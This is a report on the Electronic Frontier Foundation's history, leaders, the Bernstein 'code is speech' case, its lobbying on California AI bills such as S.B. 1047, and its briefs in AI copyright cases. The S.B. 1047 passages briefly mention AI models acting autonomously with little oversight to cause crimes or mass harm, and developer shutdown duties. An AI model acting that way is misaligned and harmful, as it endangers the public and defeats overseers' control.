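# The Electronic Frontier Foundation: its leadership and its stance on AI regulation

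## The EFF's founders, executive directors and legal tradition

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a nonprofit digital civil liberties group in San Francisco. Mitch Kapor, John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow founded it in July 1990. Its lawyers bring lawsuits over privacy and free expression, its activists lobby and campaign, and its technologists develop software. Since about 2000 it has had three executive directors: Shari Steele, Cindy Cohn and, from 1 June 2026, Nicole Ozer. AI is now one of its main subjects. People who argue that AI safety laws violate free speech often rely on a 1990s case about encryption software that Cohn litigated for the EFF.

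### The founding

In 1990 the US Secret Service was pursuing computer hackers, often with little understanding of computers. That May, an FBI agent looking for stolen Apple source code visited Barlow, a Wyoming cattle rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead. Barlow (1990) wrote that he had to explain to the agent what the crime would consist of. He posted an account of the visit on the WELL, an online forum. Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, had received a similar visit, and after reading the post he flew to Wyoming to talk.

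The Secret Service's Operation Sundevil had seized more than 40 computers and 23,000 disks from teenagers in 14 cities. Prosecutors had also charged Craig Neidorf, who ran an electronic magazine, for publishing an internal BellSouth document about the administration of the 911 system.

Agents looking for the same document went to Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas. By the EFF's account, they took the firm's computers and the drafts of a forthcoming game, found no copy of the document, and never brought charges. Jackson laid off nearly half the staff. When the firm got its computers back, it found that someone had opened and deleted its users' private email. On the day the EFF launched, it announced a lawsuit on Jackson's behalf. The case produced the first ruling that email deserves at least as much protection as telephone calls.

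Kapor brought money and standing in the industry, and offered to pay the lawyers before the organisation existed. Gilmore, the fifth employee of Sun Microsystems, pledged a six-figure sum by email and three years later recruited Cohn. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who joined the first board, matched Kapor's contributions. Barlow wrote the essay "Crime and Puzzlement", which became a founding document, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Invention of Digital Civil Society*.

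Neidorf's trial was an early test of the EFF's methods. The EFF offered an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, on the First Amendment right to free speech, but the judge did not admit it. The government dropped the case after four days, partly because a technical witness the EFF had found helped show that the document was harmless.

### The directors, and the split of 1994

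According to *Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2020), a short history of the group, Cliff Figallo was running the original office by 1992, and Jerry Berman became acting executive director of the whole organisation that December. The board later split Berman's job in two and hired Andrew Taubman, a management consultant, to handle day-to-day operations. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, lists Lori Fena as director in 1995. The only gap in the list of directors is between Fena and Steele.

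| Director | Time in the post |
| --- | --- |
| Cliff Figallo | original office only, by 1992 |
| Jerry Berman | acting, from December 1992 |
| Andrew Taubman | by late 1994 |
| Lori Fena | 1995 |
| Shari Steele | about 2000 to April 2015 |
| Cindy Cohn | April 2015 to the end of May 2026 |
| Nicole Ozer | from 1 June 2026 |

Berman had lobbied for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and believed in bargaining. The EFF took this approach to the Digital Telephony law of October 1994, also called CALEA, which obliged phone companies to modify their networks so that police could tap calls more easily. The law set aside about $500 million of public money for the work. The EFF had helped to defeat an earlier version, but Garfinkel reported in *Cyberspace confrontation* (1994) that it helped to rewrite this bill and then supported it. In return, it secured an exemption for the internet and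 online services and the removal of language that would have let police start wiretaps remotely without the phone company's knowledge. MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) also describes the EFF moving from opposition to negotiation to support. The ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the bill to the end.

EFF staff argued that some version of the bill would pass and that they could get better terms while their allies still held seats in Congress. One member, Michael Riddle, answered that a hard campaign might at least have embarrassed the FBI.

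Accounts of Berman's departure conflict. Meeks (1994), in *Changes in the Wind At EFF*, reported that the board fired him in October for poor day-to-day management, though the directors broadly agreed he had done well on the wiretap bill. Berman called this "baloney" and suggested that he might have wanted to leave. Garfinkel first wrote that he had resigned and then, in *A Hackers Group Is Hacked* (1995), that he had been dismissed. Meeks's account is the most detailed, and it fits a March 1994 newsletter, published months before the bill became law, in which the EFF (1994) announced that an executive director post would soon open. So it is probably too simple to say that the EFF fired Berman over the wiretap law. Still, the board decided that October to stop pursuing insider politics in Washington. Berman took the policy staff and several corporate sponsors with him and founded the Center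 for Democracy and Technology, which still exists as a separate group.

Steele gave the EFF a long period of stability. When she handed over to Cohn in 2015, she had spent 22 years there, 14 of them as director, according to eWeek's *Cindy Cohn to Take the Helm of EFF Digital Rights Group*. Soon after becoming director, Steele had offered Cohn the job of legal director. Cohn served as both legal director and general counsel from 2000 to 2015, and led the EFF's lawsuits against mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), as Benton's *Cindy Cohn to Become EFF's New Executive Director in 2015* noted. In September 2025 Cohn announced that she would step down, telling the EFF's press office that she wanted to get back into the fight more directly than the head of "a thriving 125-person organization" can. She left to look for a job in litigation.

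Ozer directed the ACLU of Northern California's Technology and Civil Liberties Program from its founding in 2004 until 2025. The EFF credits her with leading the campaign for the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which requires the government to get a warrant before accessing electronic information. She also helped to write the state's Reader Privacy Act, which sets a stricter standard for access to records of what people read. Her model law for local oversight of police and other surveillance systems inspired 25 laws covering more than 17 million people. EFF staff worked with her on both California acts, so the board chose a long-standing ally. Ozer is best known for statutes, whereas Cohn made her name by suing the government. Nearly all of those statutes restrict what government may do with technology rather than what companies may build.

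### Bernstein and "code is speech"

"Code is speech" is the principle that publishing software is expression protected by the First Amendment. The EFF traces this principle to *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper and two short programs describing it. The government treated encryption as a munition at the time, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to "export" the paper, the programs, and a set of plain-English instructions (it later dropped the requirement for the paper). Bernstein sued in February 1995. Cohn, then in private practice, led the case at Gilmore's request.

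Cohn mainly argued that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint because it made people ask officials for permission before they spoke. In a July 1996 motion, she wrote that scientists normally publish or perish, but under these rules they would "publish and perish". She added that the government's definition of software was broad enough to include algorithms, and therefore mathematics. The counterpart in AI policy is prior approval, which requires developers to get government permission before releasing a model.

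Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the rules on exporting encryption were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved regulation of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, under new rules, which Patel also struck down in August 1997. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision two to one.

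In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher reasoned that source code is text people write for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into machine-readable object code. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code also makes machines do things. Fletcher replied that a small amount of functionality cannot remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

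That made the licensing scheme a restraint on speech, but such a scheme can still be lawful if officials must decide quickly by a fixed deadline, a court promptly reviews the decision, and the government must go to court and prove its case. The export rules failed this test because their 90-day limit disappeared once officials referred an application to the President, and an applicant who lost could not appeal to a judge. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export encryption code want to run it and very few want to read it.

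Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote of software in general that "much of it surely is not" expressive, and the court took no view on object code.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months later, in September 1999, to rehear the case before a larger bench, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, and in 2003 Patel dismissed the suit without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, as Bernstein explained in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

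Cohn wrote on the EFF's site that the Bernstein case "first established" code as protected speech. Patel's 1996 ruling did come first, and programmers won the practical freedom to publish encryption, but the case left no appellate precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor who had sued over the same rules, pointed this out in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. He said the leading decision came in his own case, *Junger v. Daley*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2000.

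Even *Junger* gives code limited protection. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code, but it applied intermediate scrutiny, a standard that a well-justified rule can pass. A year later the Second Circuit applied the same standard to a program for unlocking DVDs and upheld the law against distributing it. In February 2026 Judge Krause (2026) reviewed all three cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a dispute about files for 3D-printing guns. The Third Circuit rejected any blanket rule that code is speech. Anyone claiming protection must now show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Defense Distributed (2026), which publishes the gun files, has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in September the Court told New Jersey to respond, as Edwards reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech'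 Case* (2026).

The hard question for AI is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") are published, so that anyone can run or change it and the developer cannot recall it. Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights, unlike source code, work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* was written by legal scholars who disagreed about S.B. 1047, a California AI safety bill, but agreed that the free speech objection to it was weak.

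Fletcher's first step does not seem to cover model weights, because it depended on human readers, and nobody reads billions of numbers the way a cryptographer reads Snuffle. The best counterargument comes from the DVD case, in which the Second Circuit protected even object code when one programmer passes it to another. Researchers likewise exchange weights to study them. Fletcher's second step applies more readily to AI regulation. A licensing office for research papers or training code would be open to challenge if it had no deadlines and no court review, but one with proper safeguards might survive even under her reasoning.

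### Who speaks for the EFF on AI, and who pays

The executive director reports to a board led by Gigi Sohn and leads the legal, technical and advocacy staff, who have a union. EFF's *Position Specification* (2025), the job advertisement for Cohn's successor, did not require a law degree, although the director would supervise legal decision-making. It also asked for someone to "help shape how EFF shows up" in the debate over AI, which suggests that the board did not consider EFF's stance on AI settled. Neither the advertisement nor Sohn's description of the job specifies who approves blog posts or letters about bills.

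In practice, EFF staff write the organisation's AI positions and sign them by name. Guariglia (2026), a senior policy analyst, testified to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, using the words "EFF opposes" to state the organisation's view. His footnotes cite work by Tori Noble, Katharine Trendacosta and Kit Walsh on AI policy in general, and by Adam Schwartz and Catalina Sanchez on automated decisions about people. Staff usually write about present harms, which AI already causes, such as biased automated decisions and surveillance. The EFF contrasts these with catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes or enables mass casualties or comparable damage. Concern about catastrophic risk is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which usually cost a great deal to train. Staff also work on fair use, the US rule that allows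 some copying of copyrighted works without permission, depending on four factors.

Cohn and Ozer said much less about AI in their own names during the handover. The EFF describes Ozer as an expert on the subject, but her statements on her appointment don't commit her to any AI policy. The closest she came was a post about "a future where technology works for the people", quoted in FOSS Force's *Nicole Ozer Becomes EFF's Executive Director as Cohn Returns to the Courtroom*. Cohn's farewell remarks were about privacy and government surveillance. Guariglia testified on Ozer's fourth day in the job, so his statement is better evidence of the staff's existing views than of her plans.

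Critics have accused the EFF of being too close to technology companies since the wiretap fight. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, whose earlier work the EFF had funded, alleged in 1994 that the EFF stopped objecting to the wiretap bill when the phone companies did, once taxpayers were covering the cost. Taubman answered that nobody at the EFF had wanted a wiretap bill and that being effective meant making hard choices. The charge was plausible because seven companies that Garfinkel listed, including AT&T, Microsoft and Apple, gave the EFF $407,500 in 1993, about 39% of that year's $1.05 million in contributions.

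The EFF's funding is very different now. Guariglia told Congress in June 2026 that the EFF has more than 30,000 dues-paying members, whose contributions are its main source of funds, that over 80% of that money comes in gifts under $10,000, and that corporate sponsors provide less than 5% of its funding. If so, no company or group of companies could do the EFF much damage by withdrawing its support. The figures are less informative about rich individuals. Kapor personally gave $312,546 in 1993, more than any company, and a gift like that would not count as corporate sponsorship today. The EFF has also fought government licensing of software since 1995, so it will often agree with software companies regardless of who funds it, and donation figures don't measure that agreement.

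## What the EFF told lawmakers about AI bills

The EFF's clearest lobbying record on frontier models concerns S.B. 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Wiener wanted the developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic risk, and the main technology trade groups opposed the bill. The EFF told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, the EFF wrote that it had opposed the bill.

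### What S.B. 1047 required

Legislators amended the bill ten times, judging by the versions in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that further trained someone else's covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

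The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

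Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to test the model before release, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

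The bill also covered companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses. It had to keep these records for seven years, hand them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down the customer's models. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to computing that only large companies could afford.

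### The letter of March 2024

Hayley Tsukayama, the EFF's associate director of legislative activism, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March 2024, a week before its hearing on the bill. The bill worked differently then. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning that the model could help someone cause one of the listed harms. A developer that could rule this out made a "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The bill had no $100 million threshold and covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

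In the letter, the EFF (2024) complained that the bill used vague terms. The bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a safety incident, but did not define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". Its list of hazardous capabilities ended with other threats "of comparable severity", and Tsukayama asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what metric. She feared that very few people would understand how to comply, which would leave only the richest companies in the field.

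Tsukayama thought risk assessment "should be standard", but she objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong. The bill had a 30-day grace period for good-faith errors, but she pointed out that problems might take longer to appear. She added that developers cannot control what people do with a model after its release, and quoted the AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on phishing as an example. They argued that a phishing email is just an email, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model may never receive, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.

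The example works well for phishing but less well for the harms in the bill. Ordinary phishing would not cause anything close to $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in themselves. The point about criminal penalties was also overstated. Perjury generally means swearing to something one knows to be false, so an honest but mistaken forecast would not normally count. Still, the bill called for developers to swear to what a model could do before it existed, and many lawyers would have advised them not to sign.

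The EFF was also worried about state power. Tsukayama objected to requiring cluster operators to collect and keep personal information. She found it unclear how the Attorney General, other law enforcement agencies or the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, could demand those records or the shutdown of a model. She warned of "troublesome government control" over models with legal uses. She also argued that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us".

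She liked the part of the bill that created CalCompute. She wanted the state to fund it fully so that it would not depend on the companies it was supposed to compete with, and she asked the committee to amend the bill "to focus on the creation of CalCompute". Taken literally, that meant deleting every duty the bill placed on developers, so the EFF was offering to support a different bill.

The letter contains no First Amendment argument, despite the EFF's history with *Bernstein*, probably because the bill required testing but not prior approval. Tsukayama also did not mention open source by name, though her remark about losing control after release applies most strongly to open-weight models. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI made the open-source case. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Fortune (2024) that the bill might cover models built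 by public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers as well as by large companies.

### How far the amendments met the EFF's objections

| Objection | Amendments of June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefined "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" | phrase gone | phrase gone |
| Open-ended category of "comparable" harms | kept | kept |
| Penalty of perjury | kept | removed |
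| Exemption by self-certification | removed | removed, with yearly outside audits |
| Customer records at computing clusters | kept | kept, with a small privacy concession |
| State power over shutdown | court could order a full shutdown | no longer a named remedy |
| Focus on catastrophic risk | kept | kept |
| Reduce the bill to CalCompute | not done | not done; CalCompute only if funded |

In June, SB 1047 still required company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and legislators did not remove that penalty until August. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that the August amendments replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance" and left no new criminal liability in the bill. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division and lowered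 the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases.

The June amendments removed the self-certified exemption and required every developer of a covered model to assess its risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) thought it confusing to ask developers to judge a model before it existed, and saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all models of that size as risky. The amendments also barred release from 2028 without a certificate from an accredited auditor. This was fairly close to prior approval, although the auditor would have been private. It would have given the EFF a stronger basis for a *Bernstein* argument than anything in the March text. The final bill kept yearly audits but did not make release depend on them.

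The same committee replied to the bill's critics in general, calling the requirements "not onerous" in its analysis. They applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and the risk assessments resembled national and international guidelines and procedures developers already claimed to follow. Developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so a company that published a model's weights would not have to switch off copies on other people's machines.

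By June, the committee had the stronger argument about cost. Tsukayama's fear that only rich companies could cope with the bill made more sense in March, when it could have covered a cheap model that matched an expensive one on benchmarks. Once legislators added the $100 million threshold, the bill covered only developers who were already spending a great deal.

The committee's amendments dealt less fully with Tsukayama's point about control over open-weight models after release. The final text still required a developer to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of its model, including copies that strangers had modified, would not cause critical harm. Legislators excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a developer's main precaution would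 have been to test it thoroughly before release and withhold it if it failed.

Her objection to customer records also still applied in August, though by then only the Attorney General could request them, and operators could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. But the rule was narrower than it appears from the letter, because it applied only to customers using enough computing to train a covered model, which few private individuals could afford at $100 million.

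The amendments left the shutdown power vague. Under the March text, the Attorney General already needed a court order to force a shutdown, and could get one only after harm or an imminent threat. By August the bill no longer named shutdown as a remedy, though courts could still issue injunctions. Cluster operators still had to be able to shut down a customer's models. The March text had tied this ability to "an emergency", but the final section on clusters dropped those words and did not specify who could tell an operator to use it. The EFF's complaint about this vagueness was sound, and the drafting had arguably got worse.

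No amendment could have answered the argument about attention, because the EFF was objecting to the bill's purpose. The argument is also hard to test. In the EFF's favour, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin remarked at a June hearing that "this is all we've been hearing about for the last six months". But the Senate Judiciary Committee noted dozens of AI bills that session, including some on automated decisions and the disclosure of training data. S.B. 1047 clearly took up a lot of legislators' time, but they still worked on present harms.

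### From "support if amended" to "opposed"

The Assembly privacy committee held that hearing on 18 June. While the chair was calling for opponents, the EFF's representative, Danielle Kando-Kaiser, gave its position as "support if amended". The chair replied, "Threw me off there, EFF," according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee's analysis also listed the EFF as "support if amended", along with Oakland Privacy and separately from the trade groups.

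In an October review of the legislative session, the EFF (2024) celebrated the defeat of four "dangerous" bills, including S.B. 1047, which it now said it had "opposed". It described the four together as serious threats to consumer privacy, but none of the reasons it gave against S.B. 1047 concerned privacy. It called catastrophic outcomes, such as machines taking over the world, "speculative" and repeated that the rules were abstract and confusing. It also objected to a "shaky self-certification mechanism" and said its concerns applied to the final version of the bill.

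The complaint about self-certification was largely out of date. Developers still wrote their own protocols, ran their own tests and signed their own statements, but an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the March letter, in which the EFF had found the bill too harsh on developers who misjudged their own models. If self-assessment is unreliable, the obvious remedy is more outside checking. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, asked for independent audits on those grounds in the spring, but the EFF did not ask for them in its letter.

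The example of machines taking over the world also summarized the bill poorly, since its list of harms began with weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered a similar charge from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that called the threats imaginary. The committee pointed out that leading researchers and the heads of the AI companies had themselves publicly warned of catastrophe. Their warnings make the risk harder to dismiss as science fiction, though they don't show that it was high.

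The EFF did not explain in October when its position had changed. It may have registered formal opposition during the summer, or it may have used "opposed" loosely. A letter about a bill is good evidence of an organisation's position on that bill at that date, but weaker evidence of its general outlook, partly because the letter is also a bargaining tool. A group that offers conditional support may get more of a hearing than one that simply says no. The EFF's label for its position seems to have changed more than its view did. In March it asked lawmakers to remove the safety rules. The rules stayed, and in October the EFF was glad the bill had failed.

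Wiener's next attempt, S.B. 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Encode (2025), a youth-led group that co-sponsored both bills, told legislators that S.B. 53 would set transparency requirements for the largest developers and create a consortium to develop recommendations for CalCompute. The bill also protected whistleblowers, but it had no rule on customer records and no shutdown requirement, so two of the EFF's main objections would not have applied.

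It is unclear whether the EFF took a position on S.B. 53. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named Anthropic among the supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. It did not name the EFF, but such summaries cover only the most prominent groups. The EFF's view of S.B. 1047 may not apply to S.B. 53, which dropped much of what the EFF had disliked and kept the part it had liked.

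### Other AI bills

The EFF objects to some AI bills because they are too weak. A.B. 1814, also from 2024, would have let California police use face recognition to match images from surveillance databases to possible suspects, provided that a match was not the only basis for a warrant. The EFF worked with dozens of organisations to defeat it. It said the same safeguard had failed to prevent false arrests in other states, and that police and vendors already accepted that a match alone could not justify an arrest. The bill would therefore have restricted very little while giving the practice official approval. The EFF preferred no law to this one, even though it wants legislators to address present harms such as police use of face recognition.

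The EFF objected to two election deepfake bills from the same session on free speech grounds. A.B. 2655 required platforms to block or label deceptive content about candidates, and A.B. 2839 banned distribution of some such content, even by websites and newspapers that had not created it. Newsom signed both. Less than a month later, a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of A.B. 2839 on First Amendment grounds, which supported the EFF's objection to that bill.

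A.B. 412, which legislators took up in 2025, would make developers of generative AI identify and disclose copyrighted works they had used. The EFF argued that small developers, unlike large companies, could not absorb the cost. It still opposed the bill after an amendment of 28 May 2026, while telling the Senate privacy committee that it supported "thoughtful transparency" (EFF, 2026). The cost argument is stronger here than it was against the amended S.B. 1047, because tracing the ownership of huge numbers of works is laborious for a company of any size. The EFF has also argued in court that training on copyrighted works can be fair use, in which case developers would not need the owners' permission.

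One AI rule the EFF did back was California's 2025 bill S.B. 524, which requires police to disclose when they have used AI to draft a report and to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer can then compare the software's draft with the report the officer signed. Unlike S.B. 1047, the bill regulates a government agency, covers a tool already in use, and lets a court easily check whether police have complied.

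The EFF has also challenged state laws by invoking federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. It argued in October 2024 that A.B. 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many claims over what their users post, and that federal law probably also overrode a California act on "addictive" social media features. Those arguments concern conflicts with particular federal statutes and do not imply support for a general federal ban on state AI laws. Such a ban would conflict with the EFF's advice after the S.B. 1047 veto, when it urged lawmakers worried about AI to consider "regulation that focuses on real-world harms".

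## What the EFF argued in court about AI

In court, the EFF has usually sided with AI developers. It filed briefs supporting them in at least six copyright cases in 2025 and 2026, and it backed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when the Pentagon tried to blacklist the company. It has also sued the government on behalf of unions over AI-assisted monitoring of social media.

### Why the EFF considers training fair use

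To train a model, a developer first copies huge numbers of books, articles, songs or images. Copyright owners normally control copying, so a developer without their permission needs a defence, usually fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the works, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the originals.

The EFF relies mostly on the first factor, which favours copying that is "transformative". Its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Anthropic against music publishers, used a Supreme Court definition of a transformative use as one that "adds something new and important". It cited rulings that let search engines copy images, Google scan books to make them searchable, and a plagiarism checker store students' essays. In each case a company copied whole works without permission because it needed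 them to build a tool. But none of those tools could write a new song or novel, so the courts did not have to decide what happens when a tool's output competes with the works used to build it.

The second factor tends to hurt developers who train on novels or lyrics, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. The EFF has relied on this factor more where the copied texts were summaries of the law. The third factor concerns how much was copied, and developers typically copy entire works. The EFF approvingly quoted a judge's answer that copies reasonably required for training share its transformative purpose. On the fourth factor, market effect, the EFF argues that copyright protects authors from infringing substitutes, not from competition in general.

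The EFF also warns that requiring developers to license training data would favour the largest companies. It told the court that AI would be limited to the few developers who could afford licensing deals, and that the few rightsholders able to offer them would have a veto. It doubts that artists would receive much of the money. The EFF has quoted its adviser Cory Doctorow, who compares giving creators new rights to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take.

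The point about competition is convincing for universities, nonprofits and small companies, but less so for Anthropic or OpenAI. A legislature that accepted it could exempt small developers and still make the large ones pay. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the law professor Sag (2026) makes an argument that also covers large developers. He thinks they can license concentrated collections such as Reddit, but that no market will ever exist for the trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) that a leading model needs.

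### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages and rated how well each passage answered the question. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Westlaw's editors write a headnote to summarize one point of law in an opinion, and place it above the opinion's text.

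In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He wrote that Ross meant to build a substitute for Westlaw, and that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count as harm (quoted in Sookman 2025). The standard objection is that this reasoning is circular. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence, so if the unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth fair use factor would always go against them. The judges in two later California cases, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, accepted that objection.

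The EFF filed a brief supporting Ross in September 2025 with library associations, the Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Public.Resource.Org, according to the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025). They argued that nobody can own a headnote, because it only restates what a judge decided. Even if someone could, they said, the headnotes were factual, and Bibas gave this almost no weight despite finding that it favoured Ross. The EFF also stressed that Ross's users saw only the opinions, never the headnotes.

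The EFF overstated Ross's success before that ruling. It wrote that Bibas had "initially ruled" the copying fair, but his 2023 decision largely left the dispute for trial because the parties disagreed about the facts, as *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (Englund and Marino, 2025) explains.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the headnotes had "a creative spark" and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

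The ruling was a clear defeat for the EFF, but it may not apply widely. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported that the ruling defeats fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its reasons is narrower and mentions only direct competition and similar purpose. Ross's tool was also not generative, as it could only return existing text. Still, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argued for the rightsholders' side that the reasoning threatens generative AI companies too. The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, but the best-known generative AI cases are in California and New York.

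### Bartz and Kadrey: pirated copies and market dilution

Two California judges ruled on generative models within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. The Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Chaos in California* explains that Judge William Alsup considered three acts separately. He held that training was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a digital library was not.

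Alsup sent the claims over the pirated copies to trial. The law firm Husch Blackwell said damages could in theory have exceeded a trillion dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills reported that the settlement was approved in July 2026. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, complained that Alsup had ruled on training before the parties finished gathering evidence.

The EFF wrote that *Bartz* "gets it spot on", but did not mention the pirated books. It addressed them in August 2026 in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, another suit over training data. The Chamber of Progress is the technology trade group that had opposed S.B. 1047. The plaintiffs argued that developers cannot claim fair use, even for a transformative purpose, unless they lawfully acquired every copy in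 the dataset. The EFF replied that Alsup had only expressed "doubts" about whether using pirated copies could ever be fair, and had expressly declined to decide the case on that basis. It feared that a rule about the origin of data would endanger useful research, and cited datasets such as LAION-5B, a large open collection of images and captions.

The EFF is right that Alsup set no general rule. But he did reject the fair use defence for the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in its library, so a developer can win on training and still have to pay a great deal over how it got the books. Researchers who collect public web pages are also in a different position from a company that downloads books it could have bought, and a court could rule against the company without affecting the researchers.

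In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria was more lenient about piracy but much more doubtful that training was fair use. Meta had taken books from pirate collections such as LibGen, known as "shadow libraries". Chhabria thought it was circular to call the downloads piracy and conclude that they could not be fair use, because fair use determines when unauthorised copying is lawful. He ruled for Meta, but wrote that training without a licence would be illegal in most cases because models can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. He called this market dilution and said the authors had lost because they brought no real evidence of it, as Manatt's *Making Sense of the First Two Gen AI Fair Use Rulings* explained.

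The EFF made three objections to the dilution theory:

- Chhabria treated market harm as the most important factor, although the Supreme Court held in 1994 that no single factor controls.
- He assumed that developers train a model on one kind of work in order to produce more of the same kind.
- Copyright does not protect authors against new works that infringe nothing. If new expression competes with old, that is "a feature, not a bug".

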